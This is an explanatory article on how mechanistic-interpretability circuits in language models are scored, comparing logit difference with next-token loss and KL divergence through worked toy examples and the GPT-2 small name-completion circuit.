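# Logit difference versus full next-token loss as the behaviour a circuit explains

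## What a circuit is and how its score is computed

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. In language models, much of this work is a search for circuits. A circuit is a small part of the network that, researchers claim, produces a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. To test the claim, they disable the rest of the network and measure how much of the behaviour survives. The result is usually a single number, often a percentage. Some studies measure only the gap between the model's scores for two candidate answers. Others compare the model's whole prediction, over every word that could have come next. The same circuit can look nearly complete on one measure and much less complete on the other.

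### The model and its parts

A language model takes a text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts the next token. For every token t in its vocabulary it computes a raw score, the logit z(t). A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where the sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary.

Only the gaps between logits matter. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves every probability where it was.

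Much circuit research uses GPT-2 small, a transformer from 2019. It has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, while an MLP works on each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. All later components take their input from this sum, and its final value determines the logits. The model is therefore a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) reports roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small.

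*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph of a model's computational graph that is responsible for some behaviour. The nodes can be whole layers, attention heads or single neurons, depending on how finely the researcher chooses to divide the model. The paper's own circuit, which completes names, has become the field's standard example. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary".

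### Disabling everything else

Scoring starts with a set of prompts on which the model shows the behaviour. For the name task, Wang and colleagues filled fifteen sentence templates with random names, places and objects. The researcher then picks a target quantity, a number computed from the model's output, and ablates everything outside the circuit. The researcher runs the ablated model on the prompts and compares the target quantity with its value in the intact model. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) describe the workflow of earlier circuit studies, in which researchers chose the prompts and the metric before deciding which parts of the network to examine.

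Ablating a component means overwriting its activation, the output it computes, to remove its contribution. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average activation over a set of reference prompts. Resample ablation, also known as activation patching, replaces it with the component's activation on a corrupted prompt, which is the original prompt with the key detail changed.

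The replacement value partly determines what the circuit has to do. Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on an earlier component's average output as a constant offset. Zero ablation also gave them noisy results in practice. They instead used averages over sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names filled in. These averages preserve the sentence's grammar and the fact that a name comes next, but remove the information about which name. Passing this test shows only that a circuit can pick the name once the context calls for one. Under zero ablation, the circuit would also have to include the components that determine that a name comes next.

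Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that the correct circuit can depend on the ablation method. They used a tiny transformer whose weights a compiler had generated from a known program. The program outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection in the model matters only because it carries the positions of the tokens, which do not vary from prompt to prompt. Resample ablation therefore preserves the connection's useful content, so the correct circuit under that method excludes the connection. Zero ablation destroys that content, so the correct circuit under that method includes the connection. Miller and colleagues conclude that defining a best circuit requires fixing the ablation and the metric as well as the set of prompts.

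Corrupted prompts have a similar effect. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that if the corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, which is slightly different from producing the right name.

### Three target quantities

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens and the prompt is the one about Mary and John. The table gives invented logits, with softmax probabilities in brackets, for the full model, for the circuit with everything else ablated, and for the model with every component ablated.

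| Token | Full model | Circuit alone | Everything ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 4 (0.644) | 3 (0.408) | 2 (0.175) |
| John | 1 (0.032) | 0.5 (0.034) | 2 (0.175) |
| the | 3 (0.237) | 3 (0.408) | 3 (0.475) |
| her | 2 (0.087) | 2 (0.150) | 2 (0.175) |

The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer:

logit difference = z(Mary) − z(John)

The logit difference is 3 for the full model, 2.5 for the circuit and 0 with everything ablated. In the real GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 across 100,000 name prompts, and the model gave the correct name an average probability of 49%. Researchers have to choose which wrong answer to compare with the correct one. Mueller and colleagues use the token that would be correct for the corrupted prompt. So does *Beyond Patching* (2026), which measures signal strength as the logit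 difference on the original prompt minus the same difference on the corrupted one. If an answer runs to several tokens, only the first counts. The logit difference remains a standard choice, and it is also the target in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition in locating circuits.

Next-token loss, or cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

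loss = −ln p(actual next token)

Loss computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Lower is better, and a loss of zero means the model put all its probability on the correct token. If the next token is "Mary", the full model's loss is −ln 0.644 = 0.44, the circuit's is 0.90, and the loss with everything ablated is 1.74.

KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares two whole distributions. With P for the full model's probabilities and Q for the circuit's,

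KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) × ln(P(t) / Q(t)), where the sum runs over all tokens t.

In the toy case, "Mary" contributes 0.294 and the other three tokens together contribute −0.178, so the divergence is 0.116 nats. With everything ablated, the divergence is 0.559 nats. The order of the two distributions matters, since KL(Q ‖ P) is 0.119 here. Conmy and colleagues put the full model first and recommend KL as a general default, partly because it works for any next-token prediction without having to specify a right and a wrong answer.

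In exact arithmetic, a KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that rounding turned some very small probabilities into exact zeros and made the KL infinite, for instance with Pythia-160M. Its main text therefore uses differences of logits and probabilities, although the KL experiments pointed to the same conclusions. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) checks one software library's KL calculation on GPT-2 small. Removing a single edge usually changes the output very little, and for 341 of the 739 edges in the published name-completion circuit, the library's KL score was either negative or more than 10% away from a high-precision calculation on the same logits. The ranking of the edges hardly changed, so the error matters more for reading individual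 scores than for sorting edges by importance.

### Performance and fidelity

Loss and KL divergence both depend on the probabilities of all tokens, since softmax ties them together, but loss compares the prediction with the actual next token, while KL compares it with the full model's distribution. Suppose the text had continued with "the" instead of "Mary". The loss would then be 1.44 for the full model, 0.90 for the circuit and 0.74 for the fully ablated model, so the circuit would predict the text better than the full model, and the ablated model would predict it best. The KL divergence between model and circuit would still be 0.116, because it does not depend on the actual next token.

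Loss thus measures performance, or how well the circuit predicts real text, while KL measures fidelity, or how closely the circuit matches the model, mistakes included. If next tokens occurred with the frequencies the full model predicts, the circuit's average loss would exceed the model's by exactly KL(P ‖ Q). Real text does not follow those frequencies exactly, so the gap in loss can differ from the KL.

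Studies that use the logit difference are split in the same way. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, distinguish a circuit's score on a task from its faithfulness, meaning how similar its behaviour is to the model's, measured for example by the absolute difference between their task scores. Mueller and colleagues found that the literature uses "faithfulness" for both, sometimes mixing them within a single study. A circuit that leaves out components working against the correct answer can have a larger logit difference than the full model. This counts as an improvement when the aim is to find what helps the task, but as an error when the aim is to explain what the model does.

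### From a quantity to a percentage

The simplest percentage for a logit difference is a plain ratio:

logit difference recovered = 100 × (circuit's logit difference) / (full model's logit difference)

The toy circuit recovers 2.5 / 3, or 83%. This score is negative when the circuit gives the wrong answer the higher logit, and above 100% when the circuit separates the two answers more widely than the model does.

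The score over many prompts also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first and then dividing gives 89%, while dividing first and then averaging the resulting 75% and 200% gives 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues tried both orders on the name-completion circuit and got substantially higher percentages when they divided first. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent because the denominator was close to zero.

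The plain ratio also takes for granted that a logit difference of 0 means "nothing explained". That holds if the ablated model is indifferent between the two names. It fails if the corrupted prompt swaps the names, because the ablated model then leans towards the wrong one. The remedy is to subtract a baseline, the value of the target quantity when everything is ablated. With m for the target quantity, Mueller and colleagues define

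f = (m(circuit) − m(everything ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(everything ablated))

so that 0 stands for the empty circuit and 1 for a match with the full model. If the baseline in the toy case were −3 instead of 0, a circuit with a logit difference of 2.5 would score 5.5 / 6, or 92%, where the plain ratio gives 83%. To avoid judging a search method by one arbitrary circuit size, they compute f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the graph to all of it. One summary score is the area under the resulting curve, which rewards performance. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which penalises any departure from the model, so an f of 1.2 raises the performance score and worsens the fidelity score.

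KL divergence fits the same formula. The full model's divergence from itself is zero, and the expression reduces to

share explained = 1 − KL(circuit) / KL(everything ablated)

which is the score Khadka uses. The toy circuit gets 1 − 0.116 / 0.559, or 79%. With loss in place of KL, the baseline-corrected formula gives the percentage of loss recovered, which studies of induction heads have used on real text.

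A KL value needs a baseline before it can be converted into a percentage explained, because KL is zero for a perfect match but has no upper limit. A divergence of 0.116 nats is a good result if ablating everything gives a KL of 5 nats and a poor one if it gives 0.13. The meaning of the percentage also depends on what the baseline ablates. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) used the same formula on ordinary web text and reported that its account explained 76.9% of what one attention head in GPT-2 small does. The baseline was the mean ablation of that head's direct effect on the output, so the figure is a share of one head's contribution, measured while most of the network ran normally.

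Jensen–Shannon divergence offers a scale with two fixed ends. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, M = (P + Q) / 2, and in its normalised form it is

JSD = (KL(P ‖ M) + KL(Q ‖ M)) / (2 ln 2)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) always lies between 0 and 1. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) compared circuits for ten string-editing operations. They judged raw KL unsuitable for comparison across tasks, so they scored each circuit by 1 − JSD. Among their circuits for copying a string, one with a KL of 0.120 scored 0.943 and one with a KL of 4.180 scored 0.228.

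The score can't be read as the share of the behaviour explained, even though its endpoints are fixed. In the toy case the circuit scores 0.96, but the fully ablated model scores 0.82, because its distribution and the full model's both put a good deal of probability on the same ordinary words. Dividing the circuit's JSD by the fully ablated model's, as with KL, lowers the circuit's score to 77%.

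## What a logit difference leaves out of the next-token distribution

The logit difference, the next-token loss and the KL divergence are all computed from the same logits, so a little algebra relates them. The same algebra shows when a circuit can do well on one and badly on another.

### How the other tokens cancel

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

ln p(t) = z(t) − ln Σ exp(z(u)), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

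The sum is the normaliser. It has the same value for every token t, and it is the only route by which the other tokens' logits affect p(t). Since the loss on a token is −ln p(t), subtracting the loss on "Mary" from the loss on "John" removes the normaliser:

loss(John) − loss(Mary) = z(Mary) − z(John)

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) derives this identity in a study of why language models miscount the letters in a word. In the toy example with four tokens, the full model's losses on "Mary" and "John" are 0.44 and 3.44, a gap of 3, and the circuit's are 0.90 and 3.40, a gap of 2.5. These gaps equal the two logit differences.

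The cancellation also works with more than two tokens, as long as the weights on their logits add up to zero. Datta and colleagues take the logit of the right count and subtract the average logit of the two most probable wrong answers. This equals the average loss on the two wrong answers minus the loss on the right one, and it does not depend on any other token's logit.

The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, ln(p(Mary) / p(John)). A ratio of 20 to 1 gives a logit difference of about 3.0 whether the two names together have 63% of the probability or 0.001%. If the logit of "the" in the toy full model rises from 3 to 8, the probability of "Mary" falls from 0.644 to 0.018 and the loss on "Mary" rises from 0.44 to 4.02, but the logit difference is still 3.

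Write S for the pair of names, p(S) for their combined probability and d for the logit difference. The loss on the right name then separates into two parts:

loss(Mary) = −ln p(S) + ln(1 + exp(−d))

Only the ln(1 + exp(−d)) term of the loss depends on the choice between the names, and it is small once the logit difference d is moderately large. At d = 3 it is 0.049 nats, so even a circuit that ruled out "John" completely could lower the loss by no more than that. For GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues report an average logit difference of 3.56 and an average probability of 49% for the right name. As a rough guide, if both figures came from a single prompt, the two names together would have about half of the probability. The loss on the right name would be 0.71 nats, of which the choice between the names would account for 0.03.

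### Splitting the KL divergence

The KL divergence between the full model's distribution P and the circuit's distribution Q separates in a similar way. For a token t in the pair, P(t) = p(S) × P(t | S), where P(t | S) is the probability of t given that the next token is one of the two names. Doing the same for Q and taking the logarithm of the ratio gives

ln(P(t) / Q(t)) = ln(p(S) / q(S)) + ln(P(t | S) / Q(t | S))

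The same holds for tokens outside the pair, with "not S" in place of S. Weighting each line by P(t) and adding over the vocabulary gives

KL(P ‖ Q) = KL(S or not S) + p(S) × KL(within S) + p(not S) × KL(outside S)

The pair-mass term, KL(S or not S), compares how much probability the two distributions give to the names as a group:

KL(S or not S) = p(S) × ln(p(S) / q(S)) + p(not S) × ln(p(not S) / q(not S))

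The within-pair term compares how each distribution splits the probability it gives the two names between "Mary" and "John", and the outside term compares how each splits the rest among all other tokens.

This is a case of the chain rule for KL divergence. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) states the general rule, which compares two joint distributions on one variable, then on the other given the first. Here the first variable is whether the next token is one of the two names. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) uses the same split to analyse interventions inside language models, with a set of answer tokens in place of the two names. The conditional distributions are defined only if both models give the answer tokens a combined probability strictly between 0 and 1, which softmax guarantees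 in exact arithmetic.

Within the pair, the probability of "Mary" is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), so the logit difference determines only the distribution within the pair. If the circuit and the full model have the same logit difference, the within-pair term is zero, but the pair-mass and outside terms can still take any value.

In the toy example, the KL of 0.116 nats consists of 0.111 from the pair-mass term, 0.0045 from the within-pair term and zero from the outside term. The circuit recovers 83% of the logit difference, and the missing 17% produces the within-pair term, about 4% of the KL. Nearly all of the KL arises because the circuit gives the two names 44% of the probability, while the full model gives them 68%. The outside term is zero because the logits of "the" and "her" are one apart in both the circuit and the full model.

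The split depends on the order of the two distributions. When the full model comes first, the weights p(S) and p(not S) are its probabilities. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses this order, measuring faithfulness as the KL from the full model to the circuit at the last position of the prompt. It also reports the circuit's accuracy and the probability of the correct token.

*RELAY* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a student model to imitate a teacher by matching only the within-set term. At each position it keeps the teacher's 64 most probable tokens, rescales both models' probabilities to add up to one over those tokens, and minimises the KL between the results. A student could bring this loss to zero and still differ from the teacher in the total probability it gives the 64 tokens and in its distribution over the remaining tokens. The logit difference leaves out the same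 two things for a set of only two tokens, which usually holds much less of the probability than the top 64 do.

*Strength Controls* contains the opposite case. On its gender prompts, a method that targets only the distribution outside the answer tokens reduced the mismatch in the outside term but increased the mismatch within the answer tokens. The paper also warns that the split shows where the output differs and is not evidence about the mechanism that caused the difference.

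### A fully recovered logit difference with a large KL

The table gives invented probabilities for the name prompt. Each row also shows how much the loss would change if the circuit replaced the full model and that row's token came next.

| Next token | Full model | Circuit | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0.60 | 0.20 | +1.10 |
| John | 0.03 | 0.01 | +1.10 |
| the | 0.25 | 0.04 | +1.83 |
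| everything else | 0.12 | 0.75 | −1.83 |

"Mary" is 20 times as probable as "John" in both columns, so both logit differences are ln 20 and the circuit recovers 100% of the logit difference. The KL divergence is still 0.93 nats. The names' combined probability falls from 0.63 in the full model to 0.21 in the circuit, which makes the pair-mass term 0.41, and the within-pair term is zero. The other 0.52 comes from the tokens that are not names. Among these, "the" has 68% of the probability in the full model and 5% in the circuit. The KL divergence over these tokens is 1.40, which is multiplied by p(not S) = 0.37 to give 0.52.

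Treating all the other tokens as one keeps the arithmetic short, and by the chain rule, counting them separately cannot reduce the divergence.

The loss on "Mary" rises by ln 3, or 1.10 nats. The whole increase comes from the −ln p(S) term, because the names' combined probability, p(S), falls to a third while the ratio between their probabilities stays the same.

A real circuit could behave like this if it contained the parts that raise one name's logit above the other's but lacked the parts that make a name, or a common word such as "the", likely. How often this happens should depend on the ablation method. Wang and colleagues' mean ablation, which preserves the information that a name comes next, should keep p(S) closer to the full model's value than zero ablation.

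### A weak logit difference with a tiny KL

The logit difference can also change a lot when the loss barely changes. Suppose the researcher compares the right answer with a rival that has a probability of only 0.0005 in the full model. The circuit gives the rival 0.005 and scales all the other probabilities down slightly.

| Next token | Full model | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| right answer | 0.6000 | 0.5973 |
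| rival | 0.0005 | 0.0050 |
| everything else | 0.3995 | 0.3977 |

The full model's logit difference is ln 1,200, or 7.09, and the circuit's is 4.78, so the circuit recovers 67% of it. But the KL divergence is 0.0034 nats, and the loss on the right answer rises by only 0.0045. Almost all of the KL is in the within-pair term, the part of the distribution that the logit difference measures.

The scores diverge here because the rival token already has almost no probability, so large changes in its logit barely change the distribution. The circuit's logit difference is 2.31 below the full model's 7.09, which gives a within-pair KL of 0.0056 nats before multiplying by p(S). If the full model's logit difference were 3, the same drop of 2.31 would give 0.25 nats, over forty times as much.

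Which score is better depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. If the study is about how the model rules out this particular rival, a tenfold rise in the rival's probability is a real failure, and it barely changes the KL. If the study is about what the model is likely to write next, the circuit is almost perfect. The logit-difference result can also depend heavily on the choice of rival. If the right answer were compared with "everything else" as a group, the same circuit would recover the whole gap, because the probabilities of both shrink by the same factor.

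### Which pairs of tokens count

A formula for small changes puts both examples on a common footing. If the logits change only a little,

KL ≈ ½ × Σ p(t) × p(u) × (change in z(t) − z(u))², where the sum runs over all pairs of tokens t and u.

KL is approximately a weighted sum over the logit differences of all token pairs, where each pair's weight is the product of its two probabilities. A logit difference score uses only one pair, which the researcher chooses. In the name example, the weight on "Mary" and "John" is 0.60 × 0.03 = 0.018, while the weight on "Mary" and "the" is 0.15. A small change in the gap between "Mary" and "the" therefore affects KL about eight times as much as an equal change in the gap between the names. For the improbable rival, the pair's weight is only 0.0003.

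Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, uses this formula to distinguish KL from a logit distance, which sums the squared logit changes over all tokens after subtracting the shift they share. The logit distance gives every pair of tokens the same weight, and nearly all pairs in a vocabulary of tens of thousands involve tokens that have almost no chance of coming next. A logit difference covers one pair instead of the whole vocabulary, but its weights also ignore the model's probabilities.

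Xu tested whether a change that moves the logits less also changes the prediction less. A language model computes its logits by multiplying its final hidden state by the unembedding matrix. The matrix's singular directions are perpendicular directions in the hidden state, sorted by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. Xu replaced the hidden state's component along the 5% of directions that the matrix amplifies least with an average from other documents. For comparison, Xu made changes of the same length in random directions. The tests covered ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, with 1,024 web documents for each.

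The changes along the weakest directions moved the logits less than the random changes did, but in every model they produced several times the KL divergence and rise in next-token loss. In the two Qwen models, the KL divergence was 3.5 and 4.1 times that of the random changes. Depending on the model, the changes along the weakest directions altered the most probable token in 25 to 48% of documents, compared with 10 to 29% for the random changes. Xu attributes this to the weakest directions carrying a large part of the difference between the model's two leading candidates for the next token. The effect faded as Xu raised the softmax temperature, which spreads the probability over more tokens, and reversed at high temperatures.

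Xu also applied the chain rule with the two most probable tokens as the pair. Of the extra KL over the random changes, 44 to 64% came from how probability was split between the pair and all other tokens, 27 to 51% from the split within the pair, and 1 to 15% from the split among the others. A logit difference between these two tokens would therefore measure only the within-pair part and miss at least half of the extra divergence in most cases, even though they are about as good a pair as a researcher could choose.

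Xu studied changes to the final hidden state in models of up to 8 billion parameters and did not test circuits. The extra loss compared with random changes was close to zero in the median document, and the tenth of documents with the largest values accounted for most of the total. A circuit's errors can be just as concentrated, and an average over prompts would not reveal this.

### When the rise in loss equals the KL

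Let r(t) be how often token t actually comes next after a given prompt. Replacing the full model with the circuit changes the average loss by

average rise in loss = Σ r(t) × ln(P(t) / Q(t))

If tokens occur as often as the full model predicts, then r = P and the right-hand side is the definition of KL(P ‖ Q). In the name example, weighting the changes in the table by the full model's probabilities gives 0.63 × 1.10 + 0.25 × 1.83 − 0.12 × 1.83 = 0.93, the same as the KL. On a set of prompts where "Mary" is always the next word, the loss would rise by 1.10 on average.

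For a single observed token, Xu writes the rise in loss as the KL divergence plus a correction that can be positive or negative. The correction averages to zero when the observed tokens are distributed as the model predicts, but on real text the average rise in loss can be larger or smaller than the KL divergence.

The rise can even be negative, as in the toy example when the text continued with "the". Adding and subtracting ln r(t) inside the sum gives

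average rise in loss = KL(r ‖ Q) − KL(r ‖ P)

The circuit has a lower loss than the full model whenever its distribution is closer to the real frequencies, which can happen even if the circuit contains no better knowledge. Suppose only two answers have any noticeable probability and the right one comes next 80% of the time. The full model is overconfident and gives it 0.95, while the circuit gives it 0.85. The circuit's average loss is then 0.51 nats, compared with 0.64 for the full model. But the circuit recovers only 59% of the full model's logit difference (1.73 out of 2.94), and its KL from the full model is 0.05 nats.

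The comparison reverses on prompts selected so that the right answer always comes next, where the full model's loss would be 0.05 and the circuit's 0.16. On these prompts, more confidence in the right answer always lowers the loss, while ordinary text also includes cases where that confidence is misplaced. Some researchers prefer average loss on real text as the target because training minimises it, but its value depends on which text they choose, and a low value does not show that the circuit works the same way as the model.

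### The case for the logit difference

The gaps above are a problem for the logit difference only if the circuit is supposed to explain the whole distribution, and most circuit studies have a narrower aim. To continue the sentence about Mary and John, a model has to use the facts that the text is English, that the sentence needs an object and that a name is likely, and it also has to choose the name that fits. A researcher who wants to understand only that choice needs a way to hold the rest constant.

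Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the standard set-up takes its replacement activations from a corrupted prompt, so it tests only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will find components that process the person but miss those that identify the answer as a country, because those behave the same way in both prompts. Similarly, anything that raises the "Mary" and "John" logits equally cancels in the logit difference, so the score measures the choice between the names and leaves out the components that determine whether a name comes next.

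With KL as the target, a circuit would have to include much of this shared machinery to score well. Heimersheim and Nanda consider KL a good metric for comparing the model's full output, but note that it also tracks much variation that a researcher may not care about. Conmy and colleagues still prefer to minimise KL when searching for a circuit, because a circuit's logit difference can be above or below the full model's.

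Another advantage of the logit difference is that it is close to a sum of separate contributions, one from each component of the transformer. This is because each logit is a linear function of the residual stream, apart from a normalisation step. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. On the name task, it adds 1 to the logit difference whatever the other components do.

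The same increase in a token's logit changes its probability by different amounts depending on the starting probability. Adding 2 to the logit raises a token at 0.2% to about 1.5% and a token at 50% to 88%. Once the probability of the right answer is near 1, it barely rises even if the logit keeps growing. A researcher who adds components back one by one would therefore credit the same component with a large or small effect on probability depending on the order.

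The choice between the two measures can change which part of a model looks important. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched groups of neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL while the model recalled facts about a subject. The subject's last token looked more important when they measured probability than when they measured the logit difference. When they corrupted the prompt by replacing tokens, the ratio they reported for that position was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with the logit difference. When they added noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77. Conclusions about where the model stores a fact therefore depended on the measure, and the experiment does not show which measure was right.

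Datta and colleagues use the logit difference to track how evidence for the right count builds up inside the model, since it is linear in the residual stream. At the output, they also compute the gap in probability between the model's actual prediction and the right answer. This shows how much less likely the right answer is than the model's prediction, which a logit difference alone does not convey well.

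Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a logit difference can also rise because the wrong answer gets worse, even if the right answer has not improved. The problem is most serious when the corrupted prompt makes the wrong answer likely, because any damage that flattens the distribution will then raise the logit difference. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3 and the corrupted prompt swaps the names, giving a baseline of −3. A circuit that makes every token equally likely has a logit difference of 0 and scores (0 + 3) / (3 + 3), or 50%, even though its output contains no information about the sentence.

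This failure shows up in the KL. The KL from a distribution P to a uniform one over V tokens is ln V minus the entropy of P, which is P's average loss on tokens drawn from P. If the toy full model has GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and puts almost no probability on tokens outside the four in the example, its KL to the uniform circuit is 9.9 nats. The prompt with swapped names gives a KL of only 1.84 nats, so the uniform circuit's share explained is 1 − 9.9 / 1.84, or about −4.4.

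Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing many metrics and looking briefly at all of them, since each takes little compute compared with running the model, and agreement among them is stronger evidence than any one alone. Where the metrics disagree, they trust the logit difference most. They base this on experience with patching and do not report an experiment that compares the metrics against a known answer. They also think that all metrics should agree when a researcher is confirming a finished circuit, so the choice matters less then than during exploration. That holds for a circuit meant to reproduce the whole prediction, but a circuit meant only to choose between two names could recover the full logit difference and still have a large KL divergence.

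They also suggest checking the log probabilities of the two answers separately. In the example with a fully recovered logit difference, this check would have shown both names losing 1.10 nats, a sign that the circuit had preserved the model's preference between them but lost most of its tendency to produce either. It would not have shown the drop in the probability of "the" from 0.25 to 0.04, which only a measure covering the other tokens can detect.

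## A circuit for completing names in GPT-2 small

Researchers have used both logit difference and KL divergence to score the circuit that completes the sentence about the store with "Mary". Wang and colleagues reported in 2022 that it recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues used a different ablation and different prompts and got 79%, with a KL divergence of 0.44 nats from the full model. Miller and colleagues, who call it the most studied circuit in any language model, found in 2024 that its score could rise above 100% or fall below 0% under other reasonable tests. These are early measurements on a model that is tiny by current standards.

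### The task

Each prompt names two people and then names one of them again, usually as the person who gives something to the other. Wang and colleagues call the repeated name the subject, the other name the indirect object, and the task indirect object identification. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the subject is John and the right answer is Mary. A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other.

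Wang and colleagues drew the names from a list of 100 English first names. Every name, place and object is one token long, so a given position has the same grammatical role in every prompt from the same template. Each template has two versions, one with the subject first and one with the indirect object first.

Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong name 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of the model's mistakes on this task, reports an accuracy of 79.7%, which it describes as normal for GPT-2 small. The prompts may differ, but part of the gap probably comes from the measure, since beating one other name is easier than being the most probable token in the whole vocabulary.

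Wang and colleagues also inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses. In their account of the circuit, the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, so a second mention of the right name should interfere with its prediction. As a control, they inserted a sentence that mentioned the wrong name again. The table gives the full model's averages.

| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name has the higher logit |
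|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the wrong name | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the right name | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The extra mention of the right name did confuse the model, but the control is more useful for comparing the measures. It raised the logit difference by only 0.09 but the probability of the right name by ten percentage points. If each row described a single prompt, the loss on the right name would fall from 0.71 to 0.53 nats. Only about 0.002 nats of that fall would come from a better choice between the names, and the rest from a rise in their combined probability from about 50% to 61%. So even in the intact model, changing the prompt can change the loss substantially while barely changing the logit difference.

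### The 26 heads

An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and is said to attend to the tokens with the most weight. Wang and colleagues identified 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads as the circuit and sorted them into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the subject's name to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
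| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repetition by another route, using the output of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the right name if the name movers are missing |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logits of the names they attend to |

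They found these heads with path patching. This method takes the signal that one head sends along a chosen path, such as directly to the output, and replaces it with the signal that head sends on a prompt with three unrelated names. The other heads keep their original values, except any that the path is meant to affect. If the logit difference falls sharply, the path matters. Wang and colleagues started at the output, found the heads that affected it directly, and then looked for the heads that affected those.

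The logit difference therefore determined both which heads entered the circuit and how the finished circuit scored. The search would tend to find the parts of the model that favour one name over the other and miss the parts that make a name likely in the first place.

Wang and colleagues also checked the heads' roles by other means. On average, the name movers gave the right name an attention weight of 0.59. To test whether these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

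Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident when they ablated all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They suggest that this redundancy could come from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, but they did not test this. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, they also found a small set of heads that directly affect the output. Some of those heads did not attend to either name, so the circuit may not carry over unchanged even to the next larger model.

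### How the circuit scored 87%

For the main test, Wang and colleagues kept the 26 heads active only at the token positions where the circuit uses them, or 1.1% of all pairs of heads and positions. They replaced every other head output with its average over the three-name prompts. The circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference.

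The 87% is the score of 26 heads working with all twelve MLP layers intact. Those layers matter for the task, since ablating the first one alone reversed the sign of the logit difference, and ablating all the others together brought it to −1.1.

The score also did not identify a unique set of heads. Wang and colleagues compared the circuit with a simpler one that had no backup or negative name movers and only two heads each for induction and duplicate detection. By their description, the simpler circuit has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, and it matched the model's logit difference about as well.

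To tell such circuits apart, they introduced a second criterion, completeness. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, then removing the same heads from both should leave them with similar logit differences. For a set of heads K,

incompleteness = |logit difference of the circuit without K − logit difference of the model without K|

When K was a randomly chosen set or a whole class of heads, the mismatch was small for the 26-head circuit and noticeably larger for the simpler circuit. But when the researchers built up K one head at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible, it reached 3.09 for the 26-head circuit, almost as large as the model's whole logit difference, and about the same for the simpler circuit. The 26 heads recover most of the logit difference when they are all working, but removing some of them does not always affect the circuit as it affects the model.

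Completeness is also defined in terms of the logit difference. A circuit would count as complete if its logit difference between the two names matched the full model's after any set of the circuit's components was removed from both, even if its probabilities for all other tokens were very different.

### What the replacement activations supply

The averages were taken over prompts with three different names, such as Alice, Bob and Charlie, because no name is repeated in them. In the ordinary prompts one name always appears twice, so averages over those would contain the information that a name is repeated, and the heads that detect repetition would look less necessary than they are. Averages over three-name prompts do not contain this information, so the circuit has to supply it.

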